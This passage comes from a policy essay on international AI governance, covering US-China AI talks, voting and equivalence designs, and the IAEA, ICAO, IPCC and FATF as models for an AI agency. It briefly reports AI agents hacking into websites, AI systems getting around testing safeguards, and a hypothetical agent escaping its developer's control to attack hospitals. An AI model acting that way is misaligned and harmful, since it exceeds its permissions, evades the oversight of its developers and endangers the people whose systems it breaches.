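The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have made narrower commitments. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Xi and President Trump agreed to start government talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Former officials interviewed in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) defended the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials may well want the same information about the United States.

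At a summit in Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They could not agree on what to call the subject, but both can still use the channel. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for all AI, while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use its term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

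The channel's practical details matter more, and the US and Chinese governments have not published them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

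Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, and that competition over AI would not affect this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi also called for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. If an officer approved 300 targets chosen by software in one hour, or one every twelve seconds, a human would be involved in every decision, but it is debatable whether that human would be in control.

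The relationship between the United States and China is partly a truce. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve the talks. That leeway could shrink if Chinese companies caught up. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That ties the calm to the two leaders, and Trump must leave office in January 2029. The trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting Washington tightened its limits on China's remote access to advanced chips.

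The agreement on human control has a better chance of lasting because neither leader wants to lose command of his own forces. That would still be true if the balance of power changed, unless a war made speed seem more valuable than control.

### Design tools and their costs

Countries that share an institution can rely less on goodwill if they limit what it does and how. The simplest way is to give it a narrow mandate. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told AFP in May that keeping chip exports out of the AI talks might improve the atmosphere. Dutch and Chinese ministers took a similar approach in November, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. They jointly backed multilateral rules for military AI, but the Dutch minister maintained that export controls were for his own government to decide.

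Turobov, Coyle and Harding's *Moving beyond competition* makes the broader case for proceeding field by field. It analyses 714 documents from the UN, NATO, the WTO and the OECD and recommends starting with agriculture, education, health, the environment and cybersecurity, where practical successes might build trust before countries agree on broad principles. Cybersecurity looks like the hardest of the five, because governments that would cooperate on defence also break into each other's networks. A body with a narrow mandate also cannot address anything outside it. If it tested software for monitoring crops from satellites, it could do nothing if a ministry used the same software to find villages sheltering a persecuted minority.

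An institution's voting rules determine which members it can overrule. If decisions require consensus, a democracy can block a censorship rule and an autocracy can block a rule on press freedom. A country that wants no rule at all can also block agreement, as the talks on autonomous weapons show. Governments have discussed these weapons, which select and attack targets without a human's approval, in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using the consensus rule to block negotiations on a binding treaty.

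In October 2026, 163 states backed negotiations on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee. The following month, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting them in Geneva. On 21 November, governments agreed only that experts would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Three of the four governments that Human Rights Watch named face contested elections, so a values test for entry would have done little to break the deadlock, which seems to be over military advantage.

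The General Assembly can bypass a veto, but it cannot make objecting states join a treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The landmine ban has been more effective even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Most countries destroyed their stockpiles, and the legal trade almost stopped.

Voting rules can require support from each group of countries. Since 1990, a contested decision to tighten controls under the Montreal Protocol has needed two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Suppose an AI body has 40 members, of which 8 develop advanced systems and 32 mainly buy them. Under an ordinary two-thirds rule, 27 votes are enough, so the buyers could regulate the developers without any developer's support. A double majority would also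 require votes from at least 5 developers and 17 buyers. The drawback is that members will argue over who belongs in which group, and the argument will recur as more countries develop their own systems.

A third tool lets members register exceptions. When Saudi Arabia ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2000, it announced that it would not observe any term that contradicted Islamic law. An exception this broad can make a treaty meaningless. But because it joined, the Saudi government must report to a committee of experts, which questions its delegates in public. An AI body could require exceptions to be specific and public, and let them expire unless the government renews them. If a government exempted its police from a rule on face recognition, foreign partners would at least know what it refuses to do, though the rule would not protect the people its police record.

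### Different rules that do the same job

Countries can cooperate without adopting the same law if they recognise each other's rules as equivalent. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) make a broad case for this in *Pragmatic pluralism*, a study from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. They examined 327 documents and press releases from the African Union, ASEAN, the G20 and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, and found that all four prioritised the same ten themes. To prevent biased AI, for example, APEC recommends testing systems under a regulator's supervision, ASEAN asks companies to build in safeguards, and the G20 wants training data that covers many languages and cultures. Turobov and colleagues conclude that these different tools produce the same outcome, which they call functional equivalence.

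The study establishes that these groups describe similar problems, but it does not measure whether their rules work. Some of the rules it pairs are also only loosely similar. ASEAN's guide recommends telling people when AI plays a part in a decision about them. The study treats the African Union's demand that AI should fit African culture as another route to transparency, but cultural fit would not tell someone refused a loan whether AI played a part in the decision. On data, APEC favours free movement across borders while the African Union favours state control. Both policies may be sensible, but a hospital can't follow both with the same patient's scans. The study calls them equivalent because each suits its members' economies, though it says no single framework could contain both.

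World trade law has a stricter version. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, an importing country must accept an exporting country's measures if the exporter demonstrates that they achieve the importer's level of protection. The exporter must also allow inspection. Two countries could apply this rule to software that decides on loans, even if one audits programs before sale and the other requires representative training data. They could agree that, among applicants who would repay, approval rates for men and women may differ by at most five percentage points. Each would then accept the other's method if it were shown to meet that limit.

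| Country's rule | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit before sale | 84% | 81% | 3 points | Yes |
| Representative training data | 86% | 77% | 9 points | No |

The second country can then change its rule or its software, but it cannot cite good intentions as proof of equivalence. The test still requires some shared values, because both governments have to care about the gap and agree on how large a gap is acceptable.

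### Reasons, review and a floor of rights

If an institution publishes the reasons for its decisions and lets independent reviewers examine them, outsiders can check whether it treats members alike. Even closed autocracies take part in a similar process at the UN Human Rights Council, which since 2008 has reviewed every UN member state's record every few years and published both the recommendations and the state's replies. The United States did not attend its scheduled review in November 2025. But the reviewers are other governments, which often go easy on their friends. An AI body could appoint specialists instead, but they would need access to test data that companies and armed forces want to keep secret, and some members would refuse to provide it.

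Minimum rights safeguards, such as the human rights clauses in the UN cybercrime convention, set limits that no vote or exception can remove. Demanding safeguards will keep some governments out, though, and it can be easier to enforce rights against a government that has already joined. In 2000 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, took measures against Myanmar's military government over forced labour, using a power it had never used before. Myanmar had been a member for half a century. In 2007 the government agreed to let victims complain to an ILO officer in the country without being punished. It did not always keep that promise, but a separate organisation of democracies would have had no officer there to receive the complaints.

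### Which issues need shared values

As a rough test, a subject is easier for countries to cooperate on if two officials who disagree about how much power a state should have could still agree on whether someone had followed a rule about it.

| Subject | What governments must agree on | Shared values needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing methods | How to measure the same ability in the same way | Little |
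| Incident reports | What to report, to whom and how fast | Little |
| Medical and loan software | How much error is acceptable and who may bear it | Some |
| Autonomous weapons | What human control means and which advantages to give up | Some |
| Surveillance, censorship, political speech | What a government may do to its critics | Much |

Suppose that, in a test, an AI model breaks into a power station's control system on 10 per cent of attempts. An American laboratory that gives the model one attempt will record a 10 per cent chance of success. A Chinese laboratory that allows ten attempts will record a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. One laboratory may call the same model fairly safe and the other may call it alarming. Their governments can agree on a number of attempts without discussing their political systems, and each has its own reason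 to want an accurate result.

The choice of what to test can bring values back into shared AI testing. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese safety test may include questions about the Communist Party. Other countries could share a method for measuring hacking ability without adopting those questions, but sharing a score for "harmful content" might require adopting them.

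Countries with different political systems can also share incident reports. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such an agent entered a Chinese grid operator's network, officials in Beijing would urgently want to know whether it was an attack. A useful report would give the time, the system involved, the addresses it used, whether a person ordered the intrusion and whether it has stopped. The main obstacles are practical, since reporting an incident means admitting a fault, and a government could file a false report to disguise a deliberate attack. Technical evidence and a record of honest reports would help more than shared principles.

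An international rule might give members 24 hours to remove false AI-generated content that threatens public order. Almost any government would want to remove a fake video of a dam bursting. But an interior ministry could also declare real footage of police beating protesters fake and order its removal. If the courts are independent, the person who posted the footage can challenge the order and may win, but if the ministry controls the courts, it can cite the international rule to justify hiding what its police did.

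None of the design tools solves this. Officials can't compare outcomes as they could with the loan software, because they disagree about who may decide whether the video is false. Agreeing on vague wording would leave the ministry free to use it, and an exception for journalism would protect only those the government recognises as journalists. A body with mixed membership would do better to leave political speech out of its rules and guarantee that no member has to help another suppress it.

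### Does thin agreement launder repression?

Critics can object that this sorting is too simple, because technical cooperation also helps repressive governments. Suppose a shared institute improves face recognition, and police scan a crowd of 10,000 that includes 100 activists they want to arrest. The old system finds 80 of the activists and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900 people, or 1 per cent. The new one finds 95 activists and wrongly flags only about 10 bystanders. It is better on both measures, and 15 more activists go to prison. The government can also show foreign critics a certificate from a respected international body.

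Defenders of shared institutions overstate their case when they reply that separate blocs protect no one. They argue that the police would buy face recognition anyway, and that bystanders would be worse off without the improvement. But the EU's AI Act protects people in Europe without China's consent, and refusing to sell or improve surveillance equipment can at least raise its cost. Their argument is much stronger for dangers that cross borders. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control in one bloc and attacks hospitals in another, rules that apply only in the second bloc will not stop it at the source. Separate blocs also lack the routine contacts through which officials could quickly find out what had happened.

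The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 partly supports both critics and defenders of agreements between countries with different political systems. The United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states signed this non-binding text, which accepted Europe's existing borders and included commitments on human rights. Many Western critics thought it rewarded Soviet control of Eastern Europe. But Soviet newspapers printed the text, and in 1976 dissidents in Moscow formed a group to document violations. The authorities imprisoned or exiled most of its members, and the group disbanded in 1982. By then, similar groups had formed in other countries, and Western diplomats had raised individual cases at follow-up meetings of the signatories. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the human rights commitments contributed to the end of communist rule, though historians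 disagree about how much.

The dissidents could use the agreement because it contained specific promises about their rights and a date for the next meeting. The New Delhi declaration contains no promise about rights that protesters could cite against the governments that endorsed it.

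## An AI agency modelled on the IAEA or other technical agencies

Some governments and some developers of the most capable AI systems want an agency that could check what developers do. They usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA is relevant to coalitions of countries with different political systems because rival blocs founded it together during the Cold War, and it has never required its members to hold elections.

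### How the IAEA works

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear weapons give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for electricity, medicine and farming. The Soviet government objected that this would spread bomb material without disarming anyone, but it joined the negotiations. Twelve governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Brazil, revised the agency's draft statute in early 1956, and 81 states approved it unanimously that October. Both superpowers had a reason to take part, since neither wanted more countries to build a bomb. Agreement on inspections took longer, because the Soviet Union resisted strong controls until about 1963.

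To join the IAEA, a country needs the approval of existing members, who consider whether it can meet its obligations and will respect the UN Charter. Each of the roughly 180 members has one vote in the General Conference, which meets every year and approves the budget. A Board of Governors with 35 seats makes most of the important decisions. The Conference elects 22 of the Board's members, and the outgoing Board picks the other 13, mainly from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The major nuclear powers therefore almost always have a seat, but none has a veto. Proposals usually pass if more members vote for them than against.

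The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under the agency's safeguards, which work as follows:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each facility.
2. Operators record every movement of material, and the government reports the records to Vienna.
3. Inspectors visit, count and weigh the material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras.
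4. The agency compares the records with what the inspectors found and asks about any difference.
5. Each year it concludes whether the country's declared material has stayed in peaceful use.

The comparison in the fourth step uses simple arithmetic:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of enriched uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. Its books should show 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. That means little if the measurements are typically wrong by 0.4 kg, but it needs an explanation if they are typically wrong by 0.1 kg.

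These calculations cover only what a government declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the Board approved an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries may decline to sign it.

If inspectors find a breach, the director general reports it to the Board, which can demand a remedy, suspend technical help and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The agency itself has very little power to punish a breach. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

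### Where its authority comes from

The IAEA's authority rests first on state consent, since governments accepted inspections by treaty. In return, the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons, and it commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The agency also provides what Buchanan and Keohane call comparative benefit, because few countries could check their neighbours' uranium on their own.

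The IAEA's technical independence matters too, and there is good evidence that the agency can contradict its most powerful member. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded anyway, and its own search later confirmed the finding.

The IAEA does less well on openness, since most of its reports on individual countries go only to governments, and the public usually learns of them through leaks. It also treats its members unequally. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so the agency inspects only some of their facilities. Israel, whose voters can remove their government, therefore faces far fewer inspections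 than Iran agreed to. The treaty divides countries by whether they had tested a bomb before 1967, which has nothing to do with democracy and looks arbitrary to many of the countries that had not.

### What the dispute with Iran has cost the agency

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. In 2006 both had been among the 27 members that voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, so the agreement between rival powers had already broken down.

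Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. On the day of the Board's vote, Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the 13th. They never got there, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, meaning that 60 per cent of it was the type that can sustain a chain reaction. The agency treats 25 kg of that type as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock held between ten and eleven such amounts (440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25), though Iran would probably have enriched it further before using it. Rafael Grossi, the director general, told RIA Novosti in July 2026 that satellite images had shown no large movements, so the material was probably still where inspectors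 last saw it (*Рафаэль Гросси*, 2026). He said inspectors already had the formal right to return, but in practice their return depended on talks between the United States and Iran.

In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, and in November the agency reported that it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Libnanews stresses that this is a failure of control, not evidence of diversion. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026)). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's envoy replied that the accusation reversed cause and effect and blamed the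 victim (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, but the envoy is partly right. Iran had a treaty duty to admit inspectors, had restricted their monitoring since 2021 and had enriched uranium far beyond what power plants need. But any government considering inspections can now see that a Board member helped bomb sites the agency was inspecting. No public evidence shows that the agency gave anyone targeting information. It did nothing in 2025 to forfeit its right to inspect, yet it lost much of its ability to do so, along with the trust of Iran and some friendly governments.

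Grossi added to the suspicion in 2026 by running for UN secretary-general. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for that post. *After Guterres at the UN* reports that China had reservations about Grossi's closeness to Washington and that Iran accused the agency of bias. An official who judges governments should not need their votes for the next job, however good the agency's reports are. An AI agency could bar its head from seeking such a post for several years.

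A democratic test for membership would not have prevented this, because both countries that bombed Iran hold contested elections. A promise not to attack declared sites would have been more relevant. India and Pakistan made one in 1988, and they exchange lists of the nuclear facilities it protects every January, a practice they have continued through several armed clashes. An AI agency that asked governments to declare their largest data centres would need a similar promise from every member, since attackers could otherwise use the declarations to choose targets.

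### From OpenAI's proposal to a call by twenty countries

In May 2023 OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI. The agency would oversee projects above a certain level of ability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their release. The founders wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks and leave each country to decide what an AI system may say. This would keep censorship, the subject on which countries with different political systems agree least, off the agenda. The proposal did not specify who would join or how members would vote. In June 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea, adding that only member states could create such an agency.

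Two academic papers that summer gave more detail. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes four models. An expert commission would establish what scientists agree on. A governance organisation would set standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A partnership of governments and companies would give poorer countries access to advanced systems. A joint research project would work on safety. Ho and colleagues treat these as functions that one institution could combine or several could divide among themselves.

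In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that certifies countries instead of inspecting companies. If it found that Malaysia's regulator made developers test dangerous models before release, Malaysia would get a certificate, and its companies could sell AI products in other member countries. Members would refuse products that relied on AI from countries without a certificate, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. This would give governments a commercial reason to regulate their companies well.

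In its 2024 report, the UN High-level Advisory Body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one for the time being. It preferred a lighter network of bodies, including a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. It accepted that AI might one day need an institution to monitor, verify and enforce rules and respond to emergencies. Waiting was reasonable at the time because governments had little agreement on what to verify.

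In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers advanced AI an extreme danger, published a stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a level leading models had passed years earlier. Governments would also have to register even small clusters of AI chips. The plan would stop much of the industry's existing work, so its supporters have to persuade both powers that the danger to them is serious.

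In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a more modest appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain thresholds. It refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems. Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

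The list of signatories is the best evidence so far that such an agency could win support from politically different countries. Its 22 names include two from Finland and one from the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries, not the 22 some news reports gave. Germany, Canada and the Netherlands signed the same text as Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which are members of WAICO, and Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, monarchies whose people can't vote out their rulers. But agreeing to explore an institution is easy, and the United States and China did not sign. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* noted that Britain, France, Italy and Poland were also absent.

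The two sponsors also differed over where to put the agency. According to DCNews, Finnish President Alexander Stubb preferred a body like the IAEA inside the UN but wanted to keep other options open, so that nobody would reject it just for being part of the UN. Støre thought the G7 and G20 were more focused. The choice matters for legitimacy because Kenya and Kazakhstan have a vote in the UN but belong to neither group.

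Guterres welcomed the call. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, he asked governments to set up an AI risk management framework with independent oversight by the following year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

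*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in July 2026 for a US-led standards body modelled on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The new body could move faster than the UN, but people in Kenya or France would have no vote over whoever supervised it.

| Proposal | Powers | Members | Voting |
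|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, 2023 | Inspect, audit and restrict powerful systems | Not specified | Not specified |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Certify countries, backed by trade limits | States that adopt the standards | No detailed rule |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Ban large training runs, register chips | A coalition led by the United States and China | Weight given to the two leaders |
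| Norway and Finland, 2026 | Set standards, enable verification, convene governments | UN member states | Not specified |

Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* criticizes an open letter on AI for calling for institutions without specifying who would control them, and most plans for an AI agency have the same flaw. If an agency copied the IAEA's Board, eighteen governments could block the release of an American model they considered too dangerous, even if the United States objected, so the United States would probably not join. The United States and China would be more likely to join if each had a veto, but each could then block action against its own companies, which are the ones that matter most. The double majority used for the Montreal Protocol is a possible compromise.

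On Scherz's account, an agency that could order a company to stop training a model would owe rights to the people its orders affect. The IAEA offers individuals no such rights, but there is less need for them because its inspectors deal with governments.

### What would an AI inspector count?

Nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium. An AI agency could count chips, computing power or models, and each would be harder to track.

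Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, since only a few companies can make them and large data centres are easy to see. But controls on chips are imperfect. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points out that within a year of American export controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making Huawei phone chips of the kind the controls were meant to block. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)).

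Computing power is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Suppose the agency had to approve any training run above 10²⁶ calculations. A widely used Nvidia chip, the H100, can do about 10¹⁵ a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. The run would then need:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A training run at the threshold would take about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. They would draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough for inspectors to notice. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds a year. After three years, a run producing the same ability would need only about 1,200 chips, which would put it far below the threshold. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink like this, but an AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold,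 and each time it would cover more universities and small companies.

Models are the hardest to count. Stealing 25 kg of uranium leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so the accounts show no loss. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about a terabyte when each is stored in one byte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could still test what a registered model can do, but that is less reliable than weighing metal, especially since AI systems have got around test safeguards. Counting therefore works best before a model exists, when its developer is still collecting chips.

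Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than critics suggest. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in Fortune (2026) that the nuclear comparison fails because governments ran weapons programmes in identifiable facilities, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure. But the IAEA also inspects privately owned nuclear plants, because governments require the owners to let it in. In the early 1980s, it also agreed with countries that enriched uranium with centrifuges on short-notice visits that let inspectors check a plant without learning its secret designs. Data centre inspectors could similarly check, for example, chips and power records without seeing the model.

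A bigger difference is where inspections would take place. The IAEA inspects mostly in countries without nuclear weapons, and the strongest powers are largely exempt. The companies building the most advanced AI are mostly in the United States and China, so an AI agency would have to inspect the two countries that can most easily refuse.

### What poorer states would get

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-armed states promised to disarm and to help other states with nuclear energy, cancer treatment and similar uses. They have kept the promise to help much better than the promise to disarm, so poorer states have reason to distrust vague commitments.

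Developing countries also have less to offer in an AI bargain. The UN High-level Advisory Body reported in 2024 that none of the hundred leading computing centres capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. Senegal could promise not to host unregistered training runs, but the promise would be worth little because nobody was planning one there. It would become more valuable as the number of chips needed for training falls, because developers trying to avoid inspectors would have more countries to choose from. A poor country with cheap electricity could then ask for much more in return.

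A fair bargain could include computing time, training for regulators and tests of whether imported software works in local conditions. For Senegal, that might mean free checks on whether a medical program works for patients who speak Wolof. The Norwegian-Finnish call is for stronger oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI, but it includes no funding. Rich members could commit to a fixed sum each year before inspections began, so that poorer members need not rely on a promise like the one on disarmament. WAICO, which already plans training and matches buyers with suppliers, might supply some of these benefits. But an agency that relied on WAICO for the benefits and on Western governments for the tests would risk becoming two blocs in all but name.

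### Standards and audits on the aviation model

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, writes the rules that allow an aircraft from one country to land safely in another. Its Council of 36 governments adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, or 24 votes. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of all members object. A government that cannot comply must notify ICAO, which publishes the difference so that other countries know which rules that country's airlines do not follow.

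ICAO also audits governments. In 2015 its auditors found serious gaps in Thailand's supervision of its airlines, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. Thailand's military government strengthened the aviation regulator, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017. Everyone involved could agree on whether the regulator had enough qualified inspectors without agreeing on how Thais should choose their government.

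This model needs almost no agreement on democracy. All the publicly named members of WAICO already belong to ICAO, as does every Western state. The model would suit AI in medicine, transport and banking, where accidents are visible and a supplier loses business if other countries distrust its regulator.

The aviation model fits the most dangerous AI systems less well. If Pakistan gives notice of an exception on runway lighting, pilots can plan for it, but a country's neighbours get little protection from notice of an exception on securing models that can break into power grids. Aviation experts also have decades of accident reports to learn from, while AI testers still disagree about how to measure the relevant abilities. The aviation treaty also excludes military aircraft, so copying it would leave out military AI.

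### The climate panel and the UN Scientific Panel

Since 1988 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has asked scientists to review climate research and report what they know and how sure they are, but it doesn't set rules. Governments approve the summary line by line and by consensus, while the scientists control the much longer chapters behind it. As a result, governments that disagree about much else have accepted the same findings. But governments also bargain over the summary's wording, and a full round of reports takes five to seven years.

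The nearest AI counterpart is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality, so neither China nor the United States can supply more than 5 per cent of the panel. It reports every year, and the General Assembly's resolution does not let governments approve the text line by line. The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, when Guterres urged experts from leading AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

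Guterres told the Security Council in November that the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). That would help a health minister in Zambia, who might otherwise rely on American or Chinese suppliers' claims about their products. But while climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, AI companies hold most of the evidence about their newest models, and the panel has no right to demand it.

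A scientific panel can work without agreement on elections, but its members must be able to contradict their own governments without losing their jobs or their freedom. This is harder to guarantee for scientists in closed autocracies. The panel's mixed membership and published reasoning reduce the problem, since thirty-nine colleagues can challenge a claim that one member was pressured to make. Western states and WAICO members already take part in the panel together. The main resistance has come from the elected government of the United States, which voted against the panel's membership and in January 2026 also announced that it was leaving the climate panel.

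### The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how a small group can make rules for nearly every jurisdiction. G7 leaders created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, using a short paragraph in a summit declaration rather than a treaty. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. Roughly 160 of them had no direct vote on those standards, though many take part through regional bodies.

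FATF sends experts to assess a country's laws and regulators, not its banks. If it finds serious weaknesses, it puts the country on a public "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "black list". Banks elsewhere then check customers from that country more closely or stop dealing with them. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. A government can formally refuse the standards, but few can afford to, so on Scherz's account they are close to binding.

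Trager now wants to build an AI body this way. In a December 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, he argues that governments could set it up within months by a summit declaration. It would review countries' published laws and data from firms that supply computing power, without sending inspectors to companies, and list countries that fall short. Members could refuse to trade in AI products, chips or cloud services with those countries. Trager notes that FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and that speed is an advantage when AI changes so fast.

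Published laws are weaker evidence than Trager suggests, though, because a government could require companies to report AI accidents and then quietly exempt its favourites. FATF found this problem with money-laundering laws, and its assessors now check whether laws work in practice as well as whether they exist. An AI body would have to do the same, which would bring back some of the disputes over access that Trager hopes to avoid.

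He expects that China and the United States would probably join if their trading partners did. This is plausible for a body with broad membership, but his examples of pressure make it less so. They include Dutch chip-making machines, German optics, South Korean memory and materials from Japan and Taiwan, all from the Western side of the dispute over technology. Chinese officials could easily see such a body as export controls under another name. Palacio (2026), a former Spanish foreign minister, warns in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* that a global framework would lose legitimacy if it looked like an alliance against China. It would be more credible if Brazil, South Africa and Kazakhstan helped to write the standards from the start.

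FATF's membership suggests this is possible. China, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and the United States all belong, and the conditions for joining concern a country's economic weight and its record on money laundering, not its elections. Six of the publicly named WAICO members also belong to FATF, although it suspended Russia in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine. Two others, Iran and Myanmar, have been on FATF's black list. An AI body of this kind could therefore include both WAICO members and Western states, but some governments would experience it mainly as a source of penalties.

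The model needs little agreement on democracy to work, but it can do harm where citizens have few ways to resist. In December 2020 Türkiye's parliament cited international standards when it passed a law on terrorist financing that let the interior ministry suspend officials of civic associations during terrorism cases. Rights groups in several countries complained that governments were using the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) recommendation on non-profit organisations to harass critics. FATF rewrote the recommendation in 2023 to emphasise that controls must be proportionate and must not disrupt legitimate work. An AI agency could put a similar limit in its first standards, before an interior ministry cites them to shut down a group that uses AI to document police violence.
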